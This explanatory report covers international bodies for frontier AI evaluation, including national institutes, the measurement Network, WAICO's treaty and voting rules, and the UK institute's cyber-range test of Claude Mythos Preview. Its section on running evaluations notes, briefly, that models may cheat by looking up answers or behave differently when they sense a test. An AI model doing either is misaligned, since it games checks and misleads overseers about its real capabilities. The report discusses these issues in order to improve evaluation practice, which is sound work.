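# International bodies for frontier AI evaluation: members, mandates and the effects of competition between them

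## Frontier AI evaluation and the bodies involved

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both frontier models in the spring of 2026. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can prevent it from doing. Developers evaluate their own models. Since 2023 governments have also set up national AI institutes, which are public bodies that study or test advanced AI for a government, whether they are named for safety, security or standards.

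Several international bodies now also claim a role in this work. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). States founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) by treaty in Shanghai in July 2026. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a forum for governments, and two groups of leaders signed declarations in the autumn of 2026. None of these bodies ranks above the others. Whether their overlap weakens or strengthens oversight depends on what each body does, which is often unclear from its name.

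### One evaluation from start to finish

A good case to follow is the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026.

An evaluation starts with a question specific enough to test, such as "Can this model, without human help, break into a simulated company network and reach the final target?" "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague, because no set of tasks measures it. The UK institute began tracking cyber ability in 2023 and made its tests harder over time, moving from chat questions to capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string) and then to simulated attacks with many steps.

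Next comes access, meaning what a developer lets the evaluator use. That could be the public interface that any customer has, a version without safeguards, an unreleased model, or the company's internal records. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview before deployment and later received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. In the United States, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. The reason is practical. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a hacking task that it could have finished, and the evaluator then learns about the refusal and little about the ability. (If the question is whether the safeguards hold, of course, the evaluator needs them switched on.)

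Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do, not just what it does by default. Too little elicitation makes the score too low, but tuning prompts on the questions that count towards the final score makes it too high. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends splitting the questions into three sets with no overlap. With 100 questions, an evaluator might explore by hand with 4, tune prompts and settings on 72, and keep 24 unseen until the end.

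The UK's AI Security Institute ran the test on cyber ranges. It explains that experts build these simulated networks of machines, services and weaknesses so that each successful break-in opens the way to the next. Evaluators are supposed to watch for two problems during a run. A model may cheat, for instance by finding the answers online. It may also behave differently when something in the task suggests that it is a test, even if its output never mentions this. The Network therefore recommends small trial runs first, and then full logs of everything the model received and produced.

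An attempt counts as a success if the model reaches the end of the attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company. The newer checkpoint finished that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts are independent, 6 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate between about 31% and 83% (95% Wilson interval).

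The choice of metric can matter even more than the sample size. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, one institute might report that average, while another reports the chance of at least one success in ten tries, about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Both numbers are correct, but a minister who saw them side by side would reasonably conclude that the institutes disagreed.

Evaluators then have to explain in the report what the result means outside the laboratory. The UK ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is strong evidence about attacks on weakly defended networks and much weaker evidence about attacks on well-defended ones. Evaluators also have to decide how much to publish. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) includes a summary of members' work, in which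 Canada's institute argues for being open about purpose and method but withholding sensitive test questions and the details of successful attacks on safeguards.

The last step is the decision that the evaluation informs. In this case, the evaluation led mostly to advice. The institute urged organisations to patch regularly, control access and keep thorough logs, and it wrote guidance for defenders with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The Decoder reported that only about 50 companies had access to the model at the time. Anthropic had announced that restriction before the institute published, so it was not a response to the published results. The French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with few resources to start with the decision, by asking which results would change what someone does next.

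### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

All the work in the Mythos example is model testing. National institutes do this testing, which requires staff, computing power, secure facilities and, above all, access to the models. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Agreeing on test methods is different work, because it requires no access to unreleased models. The Network's guide, its first agreed guidance, came from this work and is still limited. It covers automatically graded tests, mostly sets of questions, and leaves tests of AI agents (systems that use tools and act over many steps) largely to other documents. The most striking result of spring 2026 came from a cyber range, which tests an agent, so the guide does not properly cover that kind of test, although much of its advice still applies. Members plan to address agents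 next.

A third job is summarising the science, which means collecting what researchers and evaluators have found and stating how sure they are, without producing new test results. The remaining job is convening states or building their capacity, either by holding the meetings where governments negotiate or by giving countries the training, equipment and expertise to use and judge AI themselves.

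People treat these jobs as one partly because official texts do. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories ask UN members to explore a single institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. No international body now does all of these jobs.

### Three levels of authority

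A body's job does not determine how much authority it has over a developer. The lowest level of authority is advice, which anyone can ignore, though advice from a respected source may still be influential. The Network's guide and the UK institute's list of precautions for defenders are both advice.

The next level up is voluntary agreement, in which a developer consents to testing and can let the agreement lapse. The US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI work this way, and any product improvements that follow from the tests are voluntary too. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also relies on voluntary participation. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, the order requests up to 30 days' early access to certain models but does not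 authorize mandatory licensing. The same analysis suggests that refusing could bring enough reputational damage and national security scrutiny to make participation close to compulsory. That seems plausible, but such pressure depends on who is in office and how much they care.

An authority can compel a developer to cooperate only if it has the legal power to do so. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Pillsbury notes that New York and California have also passed laws on frontier models. All of these powers are national, regional or local. A treaty can bind the states that join an organisation without giving that organisation any power over companies.

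Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency also published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), falls between advice and enforceable rules. Nine companies signed the November 2026 text alongside nine governments. But the developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text contains no penalty for a company that does not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text has no means of enforcement.

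The table places each body by its main job. Some do a little of another.

| Main job | Body | Authority over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreement |
| Testing models | US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Voluntary agreement |
| Testing models | European Commission, through its AI Office | Legal power |
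| Agreeing test methods | The Network | Advice |
| Summarising the science | International AI Safety Report | Advice |
| Summarising the science | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Advice |
| Convening states | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Advice |
| Convening states and building capacity | WAICO | Advice |
| Convening states | Signatories of the Call for Control | Advice |
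| Convening states and companies | Signatories of the Paris Declaration | Voluntary agreement |

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

The bodies in the table appeared within about three years, and several changed their names on the way.

- November 2023: governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI safety summit, and the UK announced its institute.
- May 2024: companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
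- August 2024: the US institute signed its first testing agreements, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced, with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- November 2024: national institutes launched the Network, under its earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
- January 2025: an international group of experts published the first full International AI Safety Report.
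- February 2025: the UK renamed its institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security".
- June 2025: the US renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the forerunner of CAISSI.
- August 2025: the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.
- May 2026: the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2026: President Trump signed the order on voluntary early access.
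- July 2026: states founded WAICO in Shanghai, and the Network presented its first guide in Seoul.
- September 2026: 22 leaders issued the Call for Control, and the UN Security Council met on AI two days later.
- November 2026: nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration.

### What would count as stronger or fragmented oversight

The number of institutions alone is a poor measure of evaluation capacity. Ten bodies could each have their own skilled evaluators, or they could all be meeting to discuss the work of a single team. Five other measures are more useful.

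- Models tested. The useful count is of different frontier models, ideally before release. Five tests of the same model are a check on each other, but they leave the other models untested.
- Depth of access. An unreleased model without safeguards can tell an evaluator more about dangerous abilities than the public version can, and internal records can add what no test would find.
- Comparability of results. Scoring has to be the same everywhere. Prompts are harder, because one that suits one model may hide what another can do. The Network accepts that prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance.
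- Countries served. This includes countries with no institute of their own, provided that they can get results and have people able to use them.
- Action taken on findings. A developer might add a safeguard or restrict access, or a government might change a rule.

Oversight is stronger when these rise together. It is fragmented when bodies repeat one another's tests, report results that can't be compared, leave whole regions without results, or let a developer choose the most lenient evaluator. Mixed cases are harder to judge. A new body might bring in countries that previously had no access to testing but make results harder to compare, and there is no obvious way to weigh one effect against the other.

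A single institute can also do well on one measure and poorly on another. The US centre had completed some 40 evaluations and had deep access, but *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Secret testing may still inform the government that ordered it, but it does not improve comparability, and it does not help other countries unless they receive the results privately.

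Action on findings is probably the weakest of the five at present. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response that the company attributed to the finding. They documented some policy uptake for 40 of a wider set of 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. Companies may have fixed some problems quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so the 86% figure does not measure how many findings they ignored. It does mean that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a test changed anything.

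Founding documents show what a body may do, and membership records show whom it might serve. Test records provide evidence about models and access, and joint tests provide evidence about comparability. Theory and experience in other fields can suggest how rival bodies might affect all five measures. Observed events can show what changed, but seldom which body caused the change.

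## Founding documents of the network of national AI institutes

The Network has no charter. Its members have described it in a series of short texts, from a statement by national leaders in May 2024 to the priorities that the institutes set in Seoul in July 2026. These texts are good evidence of the purpose that members were willing to declare in public, but poor evidence of what they then did, since an institute can promise to share its results and then not do so.

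### The Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024

Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on the idea of a network at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 and recorded it in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. The wording is cautious throughout. The leaders expressed a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. Those steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring harms and safety incidents, exchanging or jointly building evaluations, and setting up shared technical resources. They would share information about a model's capabilities and risks only "as appropriate". The last paragraph introduces the network as a "shared ambition".

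No one promised the institutes access to models. The leaders praised institutes for work on "commercially and publicly available AI systems". That phrase does not obviously cover unreleased models, although testing before release lets an evaluator give the earliest warning.

In its press release of the same day, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, the British government described the agreement in firmer terms than the leaders had signed. It announced that cooperation "will include" sharing information about models and monitoring incidents. The signed text used "may" instead, so no government had promised to build an incident-monitoring system.

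### The mission statement, November 2024

Six months later the institutes themselves met in San Francisco to launch the Network, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued a mission statement. The members presented themselves as technical bodies whose aims were to make AI safer, explain its risks to governments and the public, and propose remedies. They described the Network as "intended to be a forum" and set out four areas of work:

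- Research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI.
- Common best practices for testing, which might involve joint tests and sharing the results of each member's own evaluations.
- Guidance, meaning shared approaches to matters such as how to interpret a test.
- Inclusion of countries in every region and at every level of development, through shared information and technical tools.

The part about testing is more concrete than in the Seoul text, and the part about inclusion is largely new. The members dropped incident monitoring without giving a reason. They may simply have had other priorities, but it was one of the few items on the Seoul list that could have helped governments learn about failures after a model's release.

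Each of the four areas begins with "We plan" and includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members also limited all work to what was "in line with our mandates", so the Network could not expand what any institute was allowed to do in its own country.

There was a practical reason for the loose wording on sharing results. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) points out that companies might be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements with an institute if they knew it would share the results more widely. An institute that promised to share everything might therefore soon have had fewer results to share. Some results, such as a model's skill at cyberattacks, also bear on national security. The drawback of the looser wording is that outsiders can't tell whether a member is withholding results for good reasons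 or has stopped cooperating.

### How "safety" left the name

The United States was the network's first chair. According to *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* (Goo, 2025), the post fell vacant when Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US institute, resigned after President Trump's inauguration. According to slides from the Korean AISI, South Korea's institute, the leadership remained undecided from the Paris summit of February 2025 until July. That month the directors met in Vancouver and elected Oliver Ilott, then head of the British institute, to take over in November.

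By then both the British and the American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. Goo reported that the Americans proposed "Standards" for the Network's name and the British "Security". Japan, Singapore and Korea opposed the change. The directors did not approve it but agreed to keep collaborating on safety research despite their countries' diverging approaches, the head of the Korean institute said in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025). After the meeting, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) still described the Network's mission as advancing AI safety.

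In San Diego in December 2025, the members agreed on the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It contains neither "Standards" nor "Security", which suggests a compromise. The reasons they gave in public were general. The UK government explained in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) that the name reflected evolving priorities and the need for evaluation science to keep pace with the technology. The Korean side had resisted the change in July, but the head of its institute gave much the same explanation to Yoo (2025) in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*. Yoo also reported that the calls for a new name had been "UK-led".

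Outside commentators saw a broader change behind the network's new name. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) placed the decision in a wider run of renamings. Three weeks earlier, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, by the human rights lawyer Rachovitsa (2025), had described a "sharp turn" in British policy. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, was friendlier but also described a change of "mandate and name". The renamings continued in the United States in 2026, when NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the name of its AI consortium and announced a focus on innovation and adoption.

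CADE's word "mandate" is probably too strong. The British announcement included no new mission statement, so the members neither withdrew nor repeated their 2024 promises about risk. The language still changed a lot. The 2024 mission statement refers to risks seven times. The December 2025 announcement uses "safety" only in the network's old name and never uses "risk" or "harm".

The later emphasis on trust and adoption was not new. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes a 2024 interview in which Kelly argued that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". The British announcement kept the rest of this argument but replaced safety with measurement. Measurement can lower trust by showing that a model is dangerous, or raise it by reassuring buyers. A body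 whose stated aim is adoption has less reason to look for evidence of danger, although nothing in its texts prevents it from doing so.

The new name also had advantages, because it describes work that ten different organisations can all do, including a European regulator and an American centre whose government no longer wanted to talk about safety. The United States stayed in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting. It is unclear whether it would have left over the name, but if it had, the network would have lost the country where many of the leading developers are based. The members also had a narrower task that they could finish. Individual institutes continued to work on dangerous capabilities, and the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview four months after the renaming.

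### Priorities in 2026

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, was the first text under the network's new name to set out the members' technical positions. In it, the UK AISI described the coordinator's job for the year as leading the work of turning shared lessons into detailed documents on best practice. One question the members and companies left open was whether evaluations should use "risk models", theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants reasonably noted that a score on a public benchmark does not always measure a risk. Still, fifteen months earlier the members had presented helping governments to understand risk as a central part of their work.

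The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and presented their first guide. According to the AI Security Institute, the Network's priorities are to produce documents that support third-party evaluators and make evaluations easier to compare, and to cover AI agents next. The Institute did not mention the earlier promise to share technical tools with countries at every level of development, though the guide is public and anyone can use it.

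In 2024 the Network's members planned shared approaches to interpreting tests, but their guide does not cover how to interpret results. It also omits tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model makes a person better at a harmful task, all of which bear directly on danger. The members wrote that they may cover such areas later, and it is sensible to start with the kind of test that is easiest to standardise. As of July 2026, though, the Network's agreed guidance explained how to produce a score but did not help governments judge how worried to be about it.

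### American and British accounts of the purpose

The United States and Britain have described the Network in different terms. In a statement of 13 February, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST announced that the US centre, then called CAISI, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, along with high standards of measurement. It wanted technical practices that would "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credited CAISI with founding the Network, although ten members launched it together and the US centre took the name CAISI seven months later.

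British officials emphasized common benefit. In December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of bringing nations together and unlocking AI's benefits "for everyone". Adam Beaumont, by then the interim director of the British institute, said the aim was to help partners develop rigorous ways of testing. But Narayan also wanted Britain to "lead from the front" and shape the future of AI. Both governments expected to gain influence, though the American government was more open about whose interests it would serve.

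The American aim also predates the current administration, at least among people who advise governments. The think tank CSIS recommended in 2024 that the United States lead the Network, partly because the practices agreed there would mainly affect American companies. The EU's AI Office had to write codes of practice for developers of the most capable models, and CSIS thought it might borrow from the Network. US officials who helped shape the Network's methods could therefore influence what European regulators later asked of American companies.

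National interests can have little influence on how members calculate a margin of error, but much more on which dangers they decide to test for or what they think a developer should disclose. Those questions are among the subjects that members have left open or postponed. American influence on the finished work is clear, since the guide builds mainly on a NIST draft, and NIST said in February that the emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. This does not show that the methods favour American companies, because the NIST draft may simply have been the most complete text available.

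### Formal powers

The founding texts give the Network almost none of the machinery of an international organisation.

| Feature | Position in the Network's published texts |
|---|---|
| Treaty | None; the members have issued only statements of intent, plans and guidance |
| Secretariat | None; the US held the chair first, and the UK is coordinator for 2026 |
| Budget | None of its own |
| Voting rule | None; CSIS described consensus or opting in as the default |
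| Admission procedure | None |
| Right to see a model | None; each institute relies on its own agreements or its own country's law |

In its fact sheet on the Network's launch, NIST (2024) announced "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images used for fraud or abuse, but the Network never held that money. The US aid agency, the Australian science agency and the Korean government each committed their own funds to their own programmes, and the rest came from two philanthropies and a fund that AI developers support. The pledges total about $11.3 million, counting only one year of the Australian and Korean commitments.

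The members also admitted Kenya without any published membership criteria. Kenya was among the first members that two US cabinet secretaries announced in September 2024, while Germany and Italy, which had signed the Seoul Statement, had no seats of their own. NIST's launch announcement left governance, structure and the frequency of meetings for the members to discuss in San Francisco, and the mission statement issued the next day settled none of them. In practice, the directors have met alongside machine learning conferences, where they have made at least two important decisions, choosing a leader in Vancouver and a name in San Diego. The British announcement of December 2025 introduced the title of Network Coordinator but gave the holder no power over the other members.

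Several groups had proposed a more formal structure before the launch. Adan and colleagues, who saw the Network as more a gathering than an entity, suggested a small secretariat and voting rights for members with established institutes. The United States and Britain would probably have been permanent members of the secretariat, with others rotating through. The Future Society's *Safer together* (2024) compared three kinds of secretariat: one that rotates among members, one that stays in a single country, and one inside an organisation such as the OECD. A rotating host can pull the agenda towards its own concerns, a permanent host can look biased, and an international organisation can be slow and can make it harder for developers to share their models.

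The Network's loose arrangement is closest to the rotating one, and its agenda changed as leadership passed from the United States to the United Kingdom. However, rotation can't be the main cause, because both governments wanted a new name before the handover. A secretariat might have kept a public record of which 2024 promises the members had met, and a voting rule might have shown who gave way in San Diego, but neither would have given the Network access to unreleased models.

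The Future Society also proposed mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's test in place of its own. One evaluation of a developer's model could then have counted in ten jurisdictions. The members' texts provide only for "interoperable" principles and practices, so the Japanese institute is free to use the British institute's test result, repeat the test or ignore the result.

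## Founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO has a treaty, a secretariat, a budget, a voting rule and a procedure for admitting members, all of which the Network lacks. Its founding agreement sets out what member states will owe one another but leaves most of the detail to later decisions by the Council, WAICO's governing body.

### From proposal to treaty

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, traces the idea to China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. That initiative combined respect for national sovereignty over AI with the claim that AI should be a global public good. Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said in 2025 that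 the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will be based. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) described all 29 as founding members. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) from China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻, and by November the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38.

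A signatory becomes a member state, with a vote and an obligation to pay contributions, when it ratifies the agreement. The term "founding member" therefore overstates the status of a country that has only signed. Three ratifications are enough for WAICO to start work.

### Purposes and functions (Articles 2 and 3)

In August 2026 Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, published a commentary on the agreement's main articles. Article 2 sets out four purposes for the members: to develop AI in a human-centred way and make it available to all, to cooperate in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access to AI, and to address its risks together while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. The fourth makes safety part of the mandate, but the other three are mainly about development and access.

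Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian AI. That restriction will be awkward to apply to frontier models. Claude Mythos Preview is a commercial product, but its skill at breaking into simulated company networks would interest any army. A member could reasonably argue that testing for such a skill is civilian safety work, and another could argue that it is a military matter. Article 3 also gives WAICO six functions:

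- Build a platform that matches supply and demand among members.
- Strengthen cooperation on building AI capacity.
- Align and coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, build consensus on policy, promote interoperability and share best practices.
- Cooperate on science and technology, including open-source AI.
- Promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN process.
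- Cooperate with other international organisations.

The matching platform is the least familiar of these. A health ministry that wanted software to read X-rays might use it to find a supplier in another member state. This is trade promotion, which most national AI institutes don't do.

### Powers over models, developers and members

None of the articles that Magliveras describes lets WAICO test a model, obtain access from a developer or bind a member to a safety rule. WAICO could see an unreleased model only with the developer's consent or the help of a member state whose law could compel disclosure.

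From its first day, WAICO could test released models without asking permission if their weights are public. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test them. WAICO would still learn about dangers only after release, and it would have no such access to closed American models.

Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, but the articles he describes give little support for this. Article 7 governs how the Council votes, not what its decisions oblige members to do. States that want an organisation to be able to bind them usually write that into its charter, as they did for the UN Security Council. The only clear obligation is that members must pay the annual contributions the Council sets.

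An essay about China's 2025 proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, a site for international lawyers, argued that WAICO should have authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. However, the states that signed in Shanghai agreed only to coordinate standards and appointed no one to check whether members follow them.

The Council has some room to expand WAICO's work. It can create subsidiary bodies under Articles 5 and 6, and Article 9 allows income from "cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that WAICO may sell services. These provisions would probably allow a voluntary testing laboratory, though developers would have to be willing to use it.

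### What "align and coordinate" could mean for testing

The duty to "align and coordinate" technical standards is the part of the agreement most closely related to evaluation. At a minimum, it could require only that officials meet once a year to compare national rules. Such meetings might save some effort for a country writing its first AI law, but they would not change how anyone tests models.

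A more ambitious Council could agree on common test methods. If it adopted one set of questions about dangerous chemistry, translated it into members' languages and set the same scoring rules for everyone, results would be comparable across WAICO. Whether they were also comparable with results from the Network's institutes would depend on how each side ran its tests. If WAICO tested models with their safeguards on and the British institute tested them with safeguards off, a capable model that usually refused would look safe in WAICO's tests but dangerous in the British institute's.

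WAICO could avoid much of this by adopting the Network's guide. Kenya, which belongs to the Network and has signed the WAICO agreement, could propose it. But the Council could define safety more broadly, to include what a model may say about politics. The two bodies' results would then differ even if they used the same statistical methods.

The founding agreement calls for interoperability and shared practices. The strongest reading of this is that members would recognise each other's test results, though they would need a further agreement before one country's certificate counted in another. Countries without an institute would then get test results at almost no cost, but they would depend on the least careful tester in the organisation, because developers could choose where to apply.

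Formal decisions may matter less than which AI systems people install. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), suggests in the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that norms may spread with infrastructure and models rather than through documents. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese open model may well keep the default safety settings and judge later models by the same tests, which would align standards in practice without a vote.

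### Council, Secretariat and voting (Articles 5 to 7)

WAICO's two organs are the Council, which makes decisions, and the Secretariat, which carries them out. At its annual plenary session, the Council elects a Chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". As Magliveras points out, the agreement does not define the Chairperson's powers, so the Council will presumably do that in its rules of procedure.

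The Council first seeks consensus. If members still disagree after exhausting every effort, they vote. Two thirds of all member states must attend for the session to be valid, and a proposal passes with two thirds of the members "present and voting". A member can therefore delay a decision by withholding consensus, but it cannot block one alone once a vote begins, unless very few members are voting. The Chairperson may have the power to declare that efforts have been exhausted, and so to decide how long a member can delay a vote.

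At least 26 of the 38 members must attend to meet the two-thirds attendance requirement. If only 26 attend and all of them vote, a proposal needs 18 votes to reach a two-thirds majority. Eighteen states, or 47% of the membership, could therefore decide for all 38.

Abstentions further reduce the number of votes needed. Under the UN General Assembly's rules, a member that abstains is present but not voting. If WAICO adopts the same rule and 8 of the 26 abstain, only 18 votes count and 12 are enough. The table gives the same calculation for the 29 original signatories and for the three members WAICO could begin with.

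| Member states | Minimum attendance | Votes needed if all of those attending vote | Votes needed with some abstentions | Votes needed if every member attends and votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 12 (8 abstain) | 26 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 10 (5 abstain) | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 (1 abstains) | 2 |

Magliveras calculates lower figures, with 13 votes carrying a decision among 29 members and one vote among three. He appears to have rounded down, since 13 votes out of 20 is 65% and one out of two is 50%, both short of two thirds. His figures are right only if someone abstains. Thirteen votes out of 19 is 68%, and one vote in favour is enough if the only other member present abstains.

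His broader concern still holds after the correction. With three members, any two could outvote the third, and WAICO would be, as he puts it, little more than a bilateral arrangement. Those two could also adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before most signatories had a vote. Later members could change the rules, but only with a two-thirds majority.

The voting rule gives China no veto, and nothing in Magliveras's account suggests that votes are weighted by size or money. Any Chinese dominance of WAICO would therefore have to come mainly from something other than its vote. Blocking a proposal would take 13 members if all 38 attended and voted, and 9 at minimum attendance. China has far more formal power in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where its share of the votes is large enough to block major decisions.

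### Money (Article 9)

The Council will set each member's annual contribution on a scale that follows the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The UPU has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. Each class corresponds to a number of units, so a country in a ten-unit class pays ten times as much as a country in a one-unit class. The UPU publishes its members' classes with its budget, so a prospective WAICO member can roughly estimate its place on the scale. The Council may adjust contributions for economic development and ability to pay.

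Magliveras finds the choice of model puzzling. One practical advantage is that members do not have to negotiate a new scale. The model does not set the size of the budget, however, and without a budget no one can say whether WAICO could afford even one technical team.

WAICO can also accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each contribution, and the money may not distort WAICO's purposes. These conditions are sensible, but they leave the Council to judge its own donors and do not rule out in advance a large gift from an AI developer. Such a gift would create a conflict of interest if WAICO ever tested models or wrote standards for testing them.

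### Joining and leaving (Articles 10 and 17)

Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, and the agreement sets no criteria for membership. If the normal voting rule applies, 9 members could block an applicant at a session with the minimum attendance of 26. According to SESEC, the Council may also grant observer status to states and intergovernmental organisations, which could let the European Union or a UN agency follow the work without joining. SESEC mentions no such status for companies or civil society groups, although developers hold the information that evaluators most need.

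Magliveras expects some states never to join, especially those in the European Union, because they already have binding rules on AI. But the agreement contains so few duties that membership would do little to limit an EU country's legal freedom, so political distrust of a Chinese-led body is probably the larger obstacle.

A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but it must still meet obligations that arose under the agreement, including unpaid contributions. A government that disliked a WAICO standard could therefore leave fairly easily, which limits how much pressure the other members can apply. Magliveras thinks some members might consider leaving if the number of ratifications doesn't grow.

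### Ratification and the first programme (Article 15)

China's legislature decided to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, less than four months after the signing, and China was the first country to ratify (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then signed a decree accepting the agreement, and the government published the decree on 18 November. Казаков reported that it instructs the Foreign Ministry to notify China (*Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification, so once China receives that notice, the two countries should supply two of the three ratifications that Article 15 requires.

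The low threshold lets WAICO begin quickly, but it makes the order of ratification important. If China, Russia and one other state formed the first Council, China and Russia could pass any proposal between them. They may prefer to wait for more members before making major decisions, since rules written by two states would be hard to present as global.

The stated priority is capacity building. On 9 November, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would work to get the organisation running and focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua). SESEC names two further priorities, the matching platform and support for the UN. The emphasis has changed since 2025, when Ma put technical and ethical guidelines first.

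Some countries' choice of signatory also suggests an interest in using AI in public services. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Togo's minister for digital transformation signed two weeks later. This is weak evidence, because many other countries had their ambassadors in Beijing sign.

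The most concrete promises so far come from China rather than from WAICO. BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 world artificial intelligence conference high level meeting on global ai governance* records three that President Xi Jinping announced in Shanghai:

- 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes for developing countries over five years.
- AI application centres with six regional groupings, among them the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.
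- An AI-powered weather warning system for 30 countries.

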